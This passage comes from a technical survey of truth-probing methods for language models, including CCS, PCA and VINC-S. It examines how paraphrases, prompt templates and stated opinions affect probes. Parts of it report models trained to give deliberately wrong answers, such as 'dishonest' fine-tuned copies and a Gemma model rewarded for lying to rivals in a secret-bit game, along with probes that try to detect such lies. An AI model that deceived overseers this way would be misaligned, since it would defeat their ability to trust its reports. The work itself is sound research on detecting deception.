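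φ̄⁺ᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ φ⁺ᵢⱼ and φ̄⁻ᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ φ⁻ᵢⱼ

A unit vector w gives the scores aᵢⱼ = w·φ⁺ᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ = w·φ⁻ᵢⱼ, with group averages āᵢ and b̄ᵢ. The four terms are functions of these scores. In the last term, μ_T and μ_F are the mean activations of texts labelled true and false.

| Term | Formula | It is high when |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, V | Var(ā) + Var(b̄), across groups | Different statements get very different scores |
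| Invariance, I | −[Var(a) + Var(b)] within a group, averaged over groups | All wordings of a statement get the same score |
| Negation, N | −2 Cov(ā, b̄), across groups | A statement scores high when its negation scores low |
| Supervision, S | Proportional to (w·(μ_T − μ_F))² | Labelled truths and falsehoods get different scores |

VINC-S looks for the w that maximises

αV + βI + γN + δS

where the experimenter chooses the weights α, β, γ and δ, none of them negative. With α = γ and the other two weights at zero, this is contrast-pair PCA applied to the group averages, by the covariance identity given earlier. With only δ above zero, it is difference of means, the labelled probe that points from the mean false activation to the mean true one.

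### The combined matrix

Every term is quadratic in w, so each can be written as wᵀMw for some matrix M. The variance of w·φ̄⁺, for example, is wᵀCov(φ̄⁺)w. The four matrices are

M_V = Cov(φ̄⁺) + Cov(φ̄⁻)

M_I = −(average over groups of Cov(φ⁺ᵢ) + Cov(φ⁻ᵢ))

M_N = −Cov(φ̄⁺, φ̄⁻) − Cov(φ̄⁻, φ̄⁺)

M_S = the covariance matrix of the two points μ_T and μ_F

and the weighted sum is

M = αM_V + βM_I + γM_N + δM_S

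The task is now to maximise wᵀMw while keeping wᵀw = 1. Setting the derivative of wᵀMw − λ(wᵀw − 1) to zero gives

Mw = λw

so every candidate is an eigenvector of M. The objective at an eigenvector equals λ, because wᵀMw = λwᵀw = λ. The solution is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, where "largest" means most positive. The invariance term subtracts, so M can have an eigenvalue of −20 for a direction along which rewording changes the scores a lot, and that direction must not win over one with an eigenvalue of 4.

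An invented example shows what the groups add. In it, three features reverse exactly between a statement and its negation: truth, a combination of the answer word with sentence length, and a combination of the answer word with topic. If v is the variance of a feature's group averages and u is its average variance within groups, contrast-pair PCA on the ungrouped texts gives each feature a value of 4(v + u). VINC-S with α = β = γ = 1 and no supervision gives 4v − 2u.

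| Feature | v | u | Contrast-pair PCA | VINC-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer word combined with length | 0.5 | 3 | 14 | −4 |
| Answer word combined with topic | 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

PCA finds the combination with length. VINC-S does not, because length varies between wordings of the same statement, but it finds the combination with topic instead. Truth ranks second for VINC-S and last for PCA.

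### Erasing which wording was used

EleutherAI also removed information from the activations about whether a text was the statement or its negation and which wording it used. Suppose the third wording of every statement begins "It is a fact that", and this shifts its activations by the same vector each time. The shift is unrelated to any particular statement, but it adds to the variance within every group, so it would penalize any direction that overlaps with it, including the truth direction.

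They removed it with least-squares concept erasure, a method from *LEACE* (2023). As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains, this makes the smallest average squared change to the activations that leaves a linear classifier unable to use them to predict the label. When the experimenter knows the wording of every text, a variant of the method reduces to

φ′ᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ − mⱼ + m

where mⱼ is the mean activation for wording j and m is the overall mean. This is close to the mean subtraction in CCS, but with wordings in place of "Yes" and "No". The ordinary version is fitted to labelled activations and can then process new texts whose wording nobody has recorded.

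Erasure removes only a wording's average effect. If "It is a fact that" shifts claims about history more than claims about animals, that difference remains, and the invariance term has to handle it. Equal averages can also leave traces of the wording, because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out, a linear score can still rank members of one group above members of another more often than chance.

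After finding w, the team subtracted each negation's score from its statement's score and averaged the results over the wordings. They used labelled examples to decide which end of the direction was "true".

### The test on Quirky Models

The team compared variance with negation consistency on error-prone models from a benchmark in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make errors when it contains "Bob". Each of the 12 tasks has its own kind of error. In the addition task, models prompted with "Bob" accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In a task about capitals, they treat a region's most populous city as its capital.

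Mallen and colleagues also ranked the questions in each task by difficulty, using the size of the smaller number for additions. They called the easiest quarter "easy" and the hardest "hard". The main test trains a probe on Alice's easy questions and then measures how well it separates true from false answers on Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which people can check only simple answers and the model may be wrong or misleading on the rest.

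The choice of layer matters because later layers sometimes follow what the model is about to output. One remedy is to use the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over chance on familiar questions is at least 95% of its best. EleutherAI found that nearly every combination of weights that included variance worked well at that layer, so they also averaged the results over all layers to separate the methods. The table repeats the two figures given earlier and adds difference of means.

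| Weights | Transfer AUROC, averaged over layers |
|---|---|
| Variance without negation (best settings) | 0.648 |
| Supervision alone (difference of means) | 0.63 |
| Variance and negation equally (contrast-pair PCA) | 0.611 |

Every setting that included variance and left out negation reached the same best figure, regardless of how it balanced invariance and supervision. Paraphrase invariance therefore did not stand out among these settings, and the team judged only that it "might be slightly useful". On average across all layers, the negation term made results worse, though variance offset some of the harm. The team called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful" and found no evidence that any of the methods generalised predictably better than the others.

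The test had a weakness that matters especially for negation. The probes read activations at the answer word, but the training that gave the models their quirks covered only the token before it, so these activations were unfamiliar.

The invariance term may also have had little variation in wording left to remove. The "paraphrases" were diverse templates for posing each question, and the figures above come from a version in which every template used the same frame. Mallen and colleagues had already found that such a frame greatly affects probes trained without labels. The next table gives their results for Mistral 7B on the same transfer test. A value of 1 means the probe did as well as a labelled probe on Alice's hard questions, and 0 means it did no better than one trained to predict Bob's answers.

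| Probe | One wording | Ten or more wordings, mixed | Mixed wordings in a standard frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| Contrast-pair PCA | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Mixing the wordings ruined both unlabelled probes but not the labelled one. The frame repaired most of the damage without any invariance term. VINC-S added erasure and averaging over wordings, each of which also reduces the influence of wording.

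### The test in weak-to-strong training

EleutherAI cited a second negative result, from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a small model labelled data with some errors, and a much larger model from the GPT-4 family trained on those labels. The aim was for the large model to learn the task without copying the small model's mistakes. In one variation, the large model rephrased each input, and an additional loss penalised it for predicting differently on the original and the rephrased version. This brought no improvement on a selection of language tasks.

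The citation is accurate, but the evidence behind it is thin. The result takes up two sentences in an appendix on preliminary experiments, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues caution that they did not fully tune these methods and that some might work with better tuning. They still list consistency between prompts as a property that a good solution should have. The experiment also differs from probing because it changed the model's weights and used labels, although imperfect ones.

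Even so, the loss might not help. If the small model labels a common myth as true, it may do so in every wording. A large model that copies the mistake is then perfectly consistent, so the additional loss doesn't penalize it. A different loss did help on the same kind of task. It rewarded the large model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

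### What rewording leaves in place

Probes have the same problem as the large model in that experiment. Rewording a statement never changes its topic, as the earlier table of rival features indicates, which is why the combination with topic came first for VINC-S in the invented example. Rewording usually doesn't change a statement's plausibility either. "Humans use only ten per cent of their brains" sounds plausible to many people however it is phrased, and its negation sounds less plausible. A probe for plausibility would therefore score well on both invariance and negation.

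The same goes for text that the experimenter inserts and leaves fixed. Suppose that each review in the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment had five wordings, all followed by the same word. The combination of label and word would not vary within a group, so u would be zero and the invariance term would not affect it. Grouping could even make the problem worse, because averaging over wordings shrinks the variation due to wording and makes whatever stays fixed more prominent by comparison. The remedy is to draw the word at random, separately for each wording, and to do the same with inserted opinions.

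Text that stays the same across paraphrases can also change the model's answer. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on 995 questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context reduced its accuracy to 33.8%. If such context accompanied every paraphrase, a probe could be perfectly consistent about the wrong answer.

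### The case for stronger models

EleutherAI nevertheless recommended trying paraphrase invariance again on more capable models. The method assumes that a model gives all wordings of a claim about the same probability, which a more capable model is more likely to do. When a model accepts one wording and rejects another, its judgement varies within the group of paraphrases, and the invariance term counts against the truth direction. In the invented example, raising u for truth from 0 to 1 would cut truth's value from 4 to 2.

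Models do change their answers in this way. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a system that generates paraphrases to find ones that cause a question-answering model to make errors. The paraphrases that caused errors were slightly longer and had more complex syntax than the harmless ones, but length alone did not distinguish them.

Haller and colleagues looked for the same weakness in activations. They added typing errors to true and false statements, rearranged the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. Because they trained new labelled probes on each altered version, a drop in AUROC meant that true and false statements had become harder to separate, not just that an old probe no longer fitted. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple unaltered statements. Performance fell as the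 typing errors and odd word order made the text less like ordinary writing. Translation lowered performance more than this trend would suggest, since the translated text was no less predictable for the model than the original.

The evidence on whether size helps is mixed. The largest model that Haller and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, lost separation fastest as the text became more unusual, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. But when they measured the probabilities the models assigned to "true" and "false" as answers, the larger Llama models were slightly more robust. On the Quirky Models benchmark, transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones was better when the underlying model was more capable. That benchmark's models date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 12 billion parameters, so the conclusion about VINC-S may not hold for current models.

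However, a better grasp of paraphrase would not by itself favour truth over its rivals. A model that recognises a claim in any wording can do the same for the claim's topic and for how many people believe it. The invariance term would then lose less of the truth direction, but also less of these rivals.

### Testing a trained direction on new wordings

Paraphrases can also test a probe that never saw them in training. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two copies of each of five models (1.4 to 9 billion parameters), one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari then used labels to train a linear probe to tell the activations of the "honest" copy from those of the "dishonest" one. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.9997 for every model on the original questions, but between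 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions, little better than chance.

Zolfaghari reworded 106 questions in each of three ways: replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating the question into another language and back. The probe's AUROC dropped, which the study attributes to the probe's dependence on surface phrasing, but two of its other results fit this explanation poorly. The three kinds of rewording lowered AUROC by almost the same amount, although replacing a few words changes a question much less than restructuring it. In four of the five models, the probe also transferred to exam questions on different subjects with an AUROC above 0.99, which would be odd for a probe that depends on surface phrasing.

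Some of the drop may come from a change of copies rather than the change of wording. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment, and the copies in the paraphrase test may have been trained with different settings from those in the main experiment. Even training on random data unrelated to honesty changed activations enough for probes to tell two copies apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00.

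The result also provides little direct evidence about probes such as CCS or VINC-S. The label recorded which copy of a model produced an activation, whereas a truth probe has to separate true from false statements within one model. The probe was also supervised and trained on a single wording of each question, while VINC-S trains on several to avoid this kind of dependence. The study does show that a nearly perfect AUROC on the original wording does not guarantee a similar one on other wordings.

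A test closer to truth probing had the opposite result. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained labelled probes to separate correct from incorrect answers in their original form, then tested them on reworded answers to new questions. Their AUROC was 0.926, a drop of about 7%. Rewording accounted for only about 5% of the variance in the part of activation space that the probes used. However, the rewording was mild, since it only added phrases such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" before an answer, without changing the answer itself.

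## Prompt templates

Changing the prompt template alters the text around a statement, such as the instructions or the answer words, but keeps the statement word for word, unlike a paraphrase, which rewrites it.

| What changes | One template | Another template |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding words | Consider this claim: cats are mammals. True or false? True | Here is a sentence: cats are mammals. True or false? True |
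| Answer words | Cats are mammals. True or false? True | Cats are mammals. Is this right? Yes |
| Instructions | Cats are mammals. | Is the following correct? Cats are mammals. Answer: |

None of these edits changes whether cats are mammals. Templates also take little work, because one new template covers a whole dataset and nobody has to check that each sentence has kept its meaning.

### Normalising, averaging and penalising

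An experimenter with several templates can normalise each template's activations separately, average the probe's outputs across templates, or penalise the probe when its outputs differ between templates.

Separate normalisation mainly serves to remove the effect of the answer words. Suppose that, along some direction, the answer word adds 5 to one text of a pair and subtracts 5 from the other under template A, but only 1 under template B. Under both templates, truth adds 1 to the true text and subtracts 1 from the false one. If the experimenter pools equal numbers of pairs from the two templates, the average effect of the answer word is 3. After subtracting this average, the difference between the two texts of a pair is 6 or 2 under A and −2 or −6 under B, so a probe along this direction separates the pairs by template. If the experimenter instead subtracts each template's own means, the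 difference is 2 or −2 under both templates and depends only on truth.

Averaging helps when different templates cause different mistakes. If three templates each give 70% accuracy and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If a rival feature causes the same mistakes under all three, the vote stays at 70%.

A penalty on disagreement between templates, such as the invariance term in VINC-S, changes which direction the probe learns. EleutherAI tested that term on varied templates. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a model's own answers, training the model without labels on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 templates each. The method takes the answer that most templates produce as the target, then trains the model's outputs on the other templates to move towards its outputs on the templates that produce that answer most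 confidently. On average, agreement between templates rose by 11.6 percentage points, and the F1 score, which measures how well the answers match the correct labels, rose by 8.9.

An older method, which pulls all the templates towards one another, slightly lowered agreement in the same comparison. Hejabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which it also made the answers worse, probably because averaging good templates with bad ones gives the model a poor target. The VINC-S term has the same weakness, since it gives every template equal weight. If most templates produce the same wrong answer, training the model to follow the majority spreads that answer to the rest.

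### The spread across prompts in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 templates for each dataset. They normalised each template separately, trained one CCS probe on all of them and measured its accuracy on each template. The standard deviation of these accuracies, averaged over datasets and models, was 3.2 points. This is about half the spread of the models' zero-shot answers, which was 6.9 points, or 6.1 after calibration. The spread was 4.1 points for contrast-pair PCA and 2.4 points for the labelled probe.

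Some of the reduction may come from the scoring. Burns and colleagues kept the better of each probe's two readings, so no score could fall below 50%. Suppose a probe is right 45% of the time under one template and 55% under another. Keeping the better reading for each template makes both scores 55% and removes the spread. A small spread is also weak evidence that a probe tracks truth, since a probe with random outputs would score about 50% under every template.

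Tests that change the template between training and use are more informative. In one, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on a few pairs from a single template and tested it on all the templates for that dataset. CCS often did well, but they had picked the template with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and finding that template requires labels. Probes also transferred between tasks with different answer words. Those trained on Amazon reviews, with answers such as "positive" and "negative", averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. However, Burns and colleagues normalised the activations from each dataset separately, so using a probe this way requires a batch of unlabelled examples from the new task.

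CCS also worked when the answer word was moved from the end of the prompt to the middle, as in "The following movie review expresses a positive sentiment", followed by the review. With these prompts and a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, it reached 93.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews, about the same as with the usual prompts and a further-trained version of the model.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training on several templates improves accuracy and found no major effect. A single template was slightly worse on the reading questions in BoolQ for two of their three models. It was slightly better on film reviews with Chinchilla, where the results also varied less between runs, and on topic classification with T5. The other results were roughly equal. These findings don't contradict the halved spread, because Burns and colleagues compared CCS with zero-shot answers,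 not with CCS trained on one template. But attributing the smaller spread to the number of templates would require further evidence.

### Professor Smith and the literal instruction

Farquhar and colleagues also tested three templates that a practitioner might naturally choose. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The default template gave a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and ended in "True" or "False".

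The "literal" template began with an instruction to interpret each question literally, research each answer carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "professor" template presented the same instruction as one given to a Professor Smith, whose responses supposedly followed. Farquhar and colleagues took this text unchanged from TruthfulQA, which had found that it improved models' answers, so the text was not designed to break the probes.

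On Chinchilla-70B, probes trained without labels were less accurate with the default template than with the other two, and the gap was largest for PCA and k-means. On T5-11B, most accuracies were near chance regardless of template. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the differences were less systematic, though k-means did clearly better with the professor template.

Laurito and colleagues read through TruthfulQA and judged that its many ambiguous questions cast doubt on the results. When they repeated the test on Mistral-7B, accuracy under all three templates varied so much between probes that they drew no conclusion. They therefore switched to CommonClaim, a collection of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions. The table shows the accuracies for Mistral-7B.

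| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Contrast-pair PCA | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The model's zero-shot answers | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The effect therefore appears in a second model and on questions that Laurito and colleagues considered cleaner. Cluster normalisation changed the probes' accuracies by at most 0.01.

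They explain the gap by saying that the prompt changes the knowledge feature itself, because a model can simulate the knowledge of a capable expert. But the literal template mentions no expert, and it produced all of the gain for PCA and most of the gain for CCS. The labelled probe was also equally accurate under all three templates, which counts against this explanation because it means the default template's activations contained just as much usable information about truth. A simpler explanation is that the instruction made truth more prominent, or made some rival feature less prominent. Better answers from the model can't explain the gain, because its zero-shot accuracy fell under the professor template while the unlabelled probes improved.

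### The argument from template sensitivity

Farquhar and colleagues conclude from their test that the probes were not detecting truth. Their argument has three premises:

1. Whether a statement is true does not depend on the template around it.
2. A probe that detects truth therefore gives the same answers under every template.
3. These probes give different answers under different templates.

The first premise holds for "Cats are mammals" but can fail for an ambiguous question. Suppose someone asks what happens when you break a mirror, and the proposed answer is "You get seven years of bad luck". This is correct as an account of the superstition but false as a claim about the world. An instruction to interpret questions literally selects the second reading and so changes the right answer. A perfect truth probe should therefore respond to the instruction on such questions.

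The third premise is well supported for PCA on CommonClaim. If accuracy on the same questions rises from 66% to 79%, at least 13% of the answers must have changed. Equal accuracies would prove much less, because two templates with 79% accuracy each could disagree on as many as 42% of the questions. However, Laurito and colleagues trained new probes for each template, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) found that refitting a probe for each prompt can produce differences that a single fixed probe doesn't show.

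The second premise is the most open to dispute. A probe reads what a model computes, which an instruction can change. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that CCS requires the model to actively evaluate the truth of its input. If the model does so only when asked, a probe that fails without the request may still be a good truth probe when the request is present.

This reply can be tested on questions with known answers. If the model isn't evaluating truth under some template, a labelled probe should also do badly there. The labelled probe didn't do badly on CommonClaim, so the reply doesn't explain those results. They support the narrower conclusion that the unlabelled methods missed much of the available truth information under the default template. Those methods may still have found truth under the other two templates.

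### Asking the model to judge

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* tests the effect of such a request directly. Poulis and colleagues gave models statements such as "The city of Paris is in France.", both on their own and placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They trained supervised probes at every layer in both conditions, on arithmetic, counting tasks and facts about cities.

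In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained with and without a request had very different directions. For simple facts, their negations and their conjunctions, the directions were almost perpendicular. For counting and arithmetic, they were more alike in the last layers. Probes trained with differently worded requests were closely aligned with one another, so the presence of a request mattered much more than its wording.

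Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on bare statements to activations from prompts that included a request. Arithmetic probes lost only some of their accuracy. Probes for simple facts and their negations lost accuracy sharply at certain layers, and probes for counting tasks showed a large accuracy gap at all layers.

A probe can transfer to a new template despite a low cosine similarity if the template separates true and false statements strongly enough. Suppose that with a request, true and false statements lie 10 units apart along one direction, and each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe whose direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with that one still separates the groups by 2 units, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. If the groups were only 3 units apart, the same probe would separate them by 0.6 units and have an AUROC of about 0.66.

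The request also made some probes more general. At layer 25, a probe trained on bare one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts, negations and conjunctions. This rose to 1.0 when both the training and test prompts included a request. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to these facts without a request, but reached 0.96 with one. In the Gemma models, the request mainly improved transfer from counting tasks to simple facts. No template made probes generalise well to the harder counting tasks.

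Several controls help identify the cause of the shift. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Removing "Answer" made the directions closely resemble those for bare statements again, so the opening question was not enough to cause the shift. Poulis and colleagues also replaced the question with "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright.", keeping "Answer:" at the end. These prefixes also shifted the directions, but by less, and did not produce the same improvement in generalisation.

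This supports part of the reply to the second premise. A request changes how the model represents truth at the token being probed, so a probe can track truth under one template and fail under another. But the model did not need a request to evaluate statements, at least for simple facts, since labelled probes separated true bare statements from false ones almost perfectly. In some tasks, the request even made truth readable only at a later layer, or lowered the best accuracy. A request may also change what a probe detects. After "Answer:", the model is preparing a reply, so a probe there could be detecting the planned reply instead of a judgement about the statement. The two would differ if the model was about to give an answer it represented as false.

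### Which changes are fair

A template change fairly tests invariance if the model evaluates the same claim, in the same sense, before and after the change. The table applies this criterion to the changes discussed here.

| Change | Should the probe's answers stay the same? | What to do in training |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral surrounding words | Yes | Vary them and penalise disagreement |
| Answer words, such as "True" for "Yes" | Yes | Normalise each version separately, then penalise disagreement |
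| Wording of a request to judge | Yes, if it asks for the same judgement | Vary it and penalise disagreement |
| Adding or removing the request | Only if the model represents truth similarly in both conditions | Keep the conditions apart |
| An instruction to read literally | Only for statements with one natural reading | Remove ambiguous statements first |
| Adding evidence about the claim | No, the evidence may change the right judgement | Do not treat it as a template |

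Rewording a request can reverse the meaning of its answer words. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested labelled probes at the yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question. In one version of the question, "yes" was an admission of lying, while in the other two it was a claim of honesty or truthfulness. The median balanced accuracy, which gives lies and honest answers equal weight, was 0.82 for the first version and 0.79 for each of the others. Each version had its own probe, so the experiment is evidence that the information survives the rewording, but it doesn't show that one probe can read all three versions. An unlabelled method would first have to match the answer words by meaning.

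Mixing conditions can make the invariance penalty count against the truth direction. Take VINC-S with equal weights on variance, invariance and negation, and suppose that true statements score 1 and false ones −1 under both of two templates. The truth direction then has a value of 4. If the second template instead carries no truth signal along that direction, a true statement scores 1 under the first template and 0 under the second. The variance between statements, after averaging over templates, falls from 1 to 0.25, and the variance within each group rises from 0 to 0.25. The value drops to 4 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so VINC-S would choose a much weaker direction if its signal were equally strong under both templates.

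Added context is harder to classify, because some of it bears on the claim and some does not. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) compared three probing methods on four models. The models took relevant context into account, but context that should not have affected a statement's truth also considerably shifted the statement's position along the probes' directions. Adding irrelevant context is therefore a fair test, provided someone has checked that the context is irrelevant.

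Probes can also be too insensitive to a template. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on political claims and found that most followed political leaning regardless of what they were prompted for. Only ensembles built from many principal components agreed more with factual correctness when prompted for it. A penalty on disagreement between templates does not discourage this insensitivity.

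## Personas and stated opinions

A prompt can introduce another viewpoint by reporting someone's opinion, asking the model to speak as a character, or giving the model a reason to answer falsely. Each can change what the model writes, but they differ in what they leave unchanged. The table separates the truth of the statement, the model's judgement of it, and the expected answer (the one that best continues the prompt).

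| Change to the prompt | Example | Truth of the statement | Model's judgement | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an opinion | Alice thinks that cats are not mammals. Are cats mammals? | Unchanged | May change if Alice seems well informed | May move towards Alice's opinion |
| Speaking as a character | You are Aristotle. Does the Earth orbit the Sun? | Unchanged, unless the statement is about the speaker | Disputed | Changes where the character would disagree |
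| A reason to answer falsely | Today is opposite day. Are cats mammals? | Unchanged | Should stay the same | Reverses |

An opinion can be evidence. Suppose a model is 80% sure that a film review is negative, and then learns that Alice, who is right about 90% of reviews, thinks it is positive. If Alice's mistakes are independent of the model's, the probability that the review is positive rises from 20% to

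(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

A reasonable judgement of the review has changed even though the review is the same, so a probe whose output changed with Alice's opinion here could be reading the model's judgement correctly.

Models also defer to opinions that carry little evidence. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's unsupported wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. The rate differed by at most 4.4 points for any model between users who claimed to be beginners and users who claimed to be advanced students of the subject. Claimed expertise should have mattered more if the models had been treating the opinion as evidence. Much of the opinion's effect is therefore probably on which answer is expected.

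### Alice's opinion of a film

Farquhar and colleagues followed their "Banana" and "Shed" experiment with a more natural one, using the same film reviews and the same model, Chinchilla-70B. In the new prompt, they described Alice as an expert on review sentiment whom everyone agrees with and copies. They added "Alice thinks it is positive" after a random half of the reviews and "Alice thinks it is negative" after the rest. The prompt ended with a question about what the model thought, followed by "I think it is" and one of the two answers.

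CCS, contrast-pair PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The CCS runs had split into two groups in the experiment with random words, but they did not split here. In a plot of the top principal components, the reviews grouped first by Alice's opinion and then, within each group, by sentiment. Logistic regression trained with labels again worked well, so the sentiment could still be recovered from the activations.

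For T5-FLAN-XXL, the model trained to follow instructions, the result was as clear only after Alice repeated the opinion in several emphatic sentences.

The prompt describes Alice as an expert, which makes the result harder to interpret. A model that accepted this description would have good reason to adopt Alice's opinion, and a probe that then followed Alice would be reporting the model's judgement. The experiment shows that the probes failed to recover sentiment while a labelled probe could, but it doesn't show whose judgement they recovered instead.

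Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that the probe might only detect whether two words match. If so, it has not recovered a judgement. When the text says that Alice thinks the review is positive, the word "positive" occurs twice if the text also ends in "positive", but only once if it ends in "negative". A probe that detects this repetition predicts Alice's opinion perfectly without any representation of Alice or of opinions. The repetition would be another combination with the answer word, which subtracting the means does not remove.

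### Showing each review with both opinions

Each review in the experiment came with only one opinion. If every review came with both opinions, the probe's dependence on Alice would be visible without labels. These are the four texts for one positive review.

| Alice's opinion | Final answer | Is the final answer true? | Do the two words match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Yes | Yes |
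| Positive | Negative | No | No |
| Negative | Positive | Yes | No |
| Negative | Negative | No | Yes |

A truth probe chooses "positive" whatever Alice thinks, while a probe that detects matching words chooses "positive" in the first two rows and "negative" in the last two. The experimenter can measure how often the probe's choice changes when only Alice's opinion does. This rate is 0% for a perfect truth probe and 100% for a perfect matching probe, and measuring it doesn't require sentiment labels for the reviews.

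The same texts can also train a probe, with the two opinions treated as two versions of one item, as VINC-S treats rewordings. For example, truth might add 1 or −1 to a text's score along one direction, while matching the stated opinion adds 3 or −3 along another. Contrast-pair PCA gives truth a value of 4 and matching a value of 36, so it finds matching. With no supervision and equal weights on variance, invariance and negation, VINC-S also gives truth a value of 4. It gives matching a value of −2 × 9 = −18, because the two versions average to zero and the variance between them is 9.

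This design rejects both a probe that tracks Alice's opinion and one that tracks repeated words, but it doesn't show which of the two the original probes had found. To find out, the experimenter could state Alice's opinion without using either answer word, as in "Alice would happily watch it again." If the probe still tracked her opinion, repetition could not be the explanation.

### Alice's answers about companies

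In another experiment, which used the topic questions from DBpedia, Alice's position had to be inferred. The prompt began with a few examples that Alice had answered. In the default version, all the answers were correct. In the modified version, Alice answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company, and the examples included a dislike of capitalism as the reason. Half of the texts that followed were about companies.

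A probe that tracked Alice's opinions would classify statements about the other topics correctly and statements about companies incorrectly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used only the other topics to decide which end of each probe counted as "true". If they had made a separate choice for companies, picking the end that gave higher accuracy, such a probe would have looked accurate there too.

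On Chinchilla-70B, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on everything else. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers. But the activations formed four clusters, which a method could also have divided by topic or by Alice's answers.

Repeated words can't explain this result, because Alice had not yet answered the question about the final text. But Farquhar and colleagues use the word "opinion" loosely for what the probes found. In the prompt, Alice gives the wrong answer on purpose, with no suggestion that she mistakes companies for animals or films. The probes that went wrong about companies were tracking the answer Alice would give, which differs from both the truth and what she believes.

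Models can also represent what a character believes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used short stories whose protagonist could hold a different belief from an all-knowing observer. Linear probes on some attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, could decode both beliefs. On most heads, probes for the protagonist's belief did no better than a baseline.

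### The misleading prefix

In their original study, Burns and colleagues tried to separate truth from the expected answer by adding a prefix of wrong answers. The prefix clearly affected only one model, UnifiedQA, and its effect on CCS there depended on which activations the probe used.

| UnifiedQA | Without the prefix | With the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot answers | 80.4% | 70.9% |
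| CCS on encoder activations | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| CCS on decoder activations | 81.0% | 73.5% |

UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the prompt, and a decoder, which generates the answer. Probes on the encoder kept their accuracy, while probes on the decoder lost 7.5 points, nearly as much as the model's own answers did. This fits the idea that activations close to the output carry the expected answer, and it means that whether CCS looks robust depends on which activations are probed.

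Something other than imitation could explain the fall in the model's accuracy. If UnifiedQA had reversed all its answers, its accuracy would have been 19.6%. It was 70.9%, so the expected answer was still the true one for most questions, and the experiment separates expected answers from true ones on only a small share of the data. A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, which also suggests that the model was reacting to an unusual prompt instead of imitating it.

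The result is still useful as a test of robustness, since the encoder probes still worked under a prompt that disrupted the model's answers. But it is weak evidence that CCS can find a truth that the model represents but does not output.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

A cleaner way to separate the two is a task in which the experimenter controls both. Jayabahu did this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. An ally or a rival then asks for it, and the model should give the ally the true value and the rival the other one. The model answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

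| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The true bit and the prescribed answer are equal on every ally trial, so a labelled "truth probe" and a labelled "prescribed-answer probe" trained only on ally trials have the same weights. This is aliasing, as with affirmative statements and polarity. On rival trials one label is the reverse of the other, so the probe's AUROCs for the two labels must sum to one. For example, an AUROC of 0.2 for the true bit means an AUROC of 0.8 for the prescribed answer.

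The main test used a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game from rewards and lied on every rival trial examined. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it.

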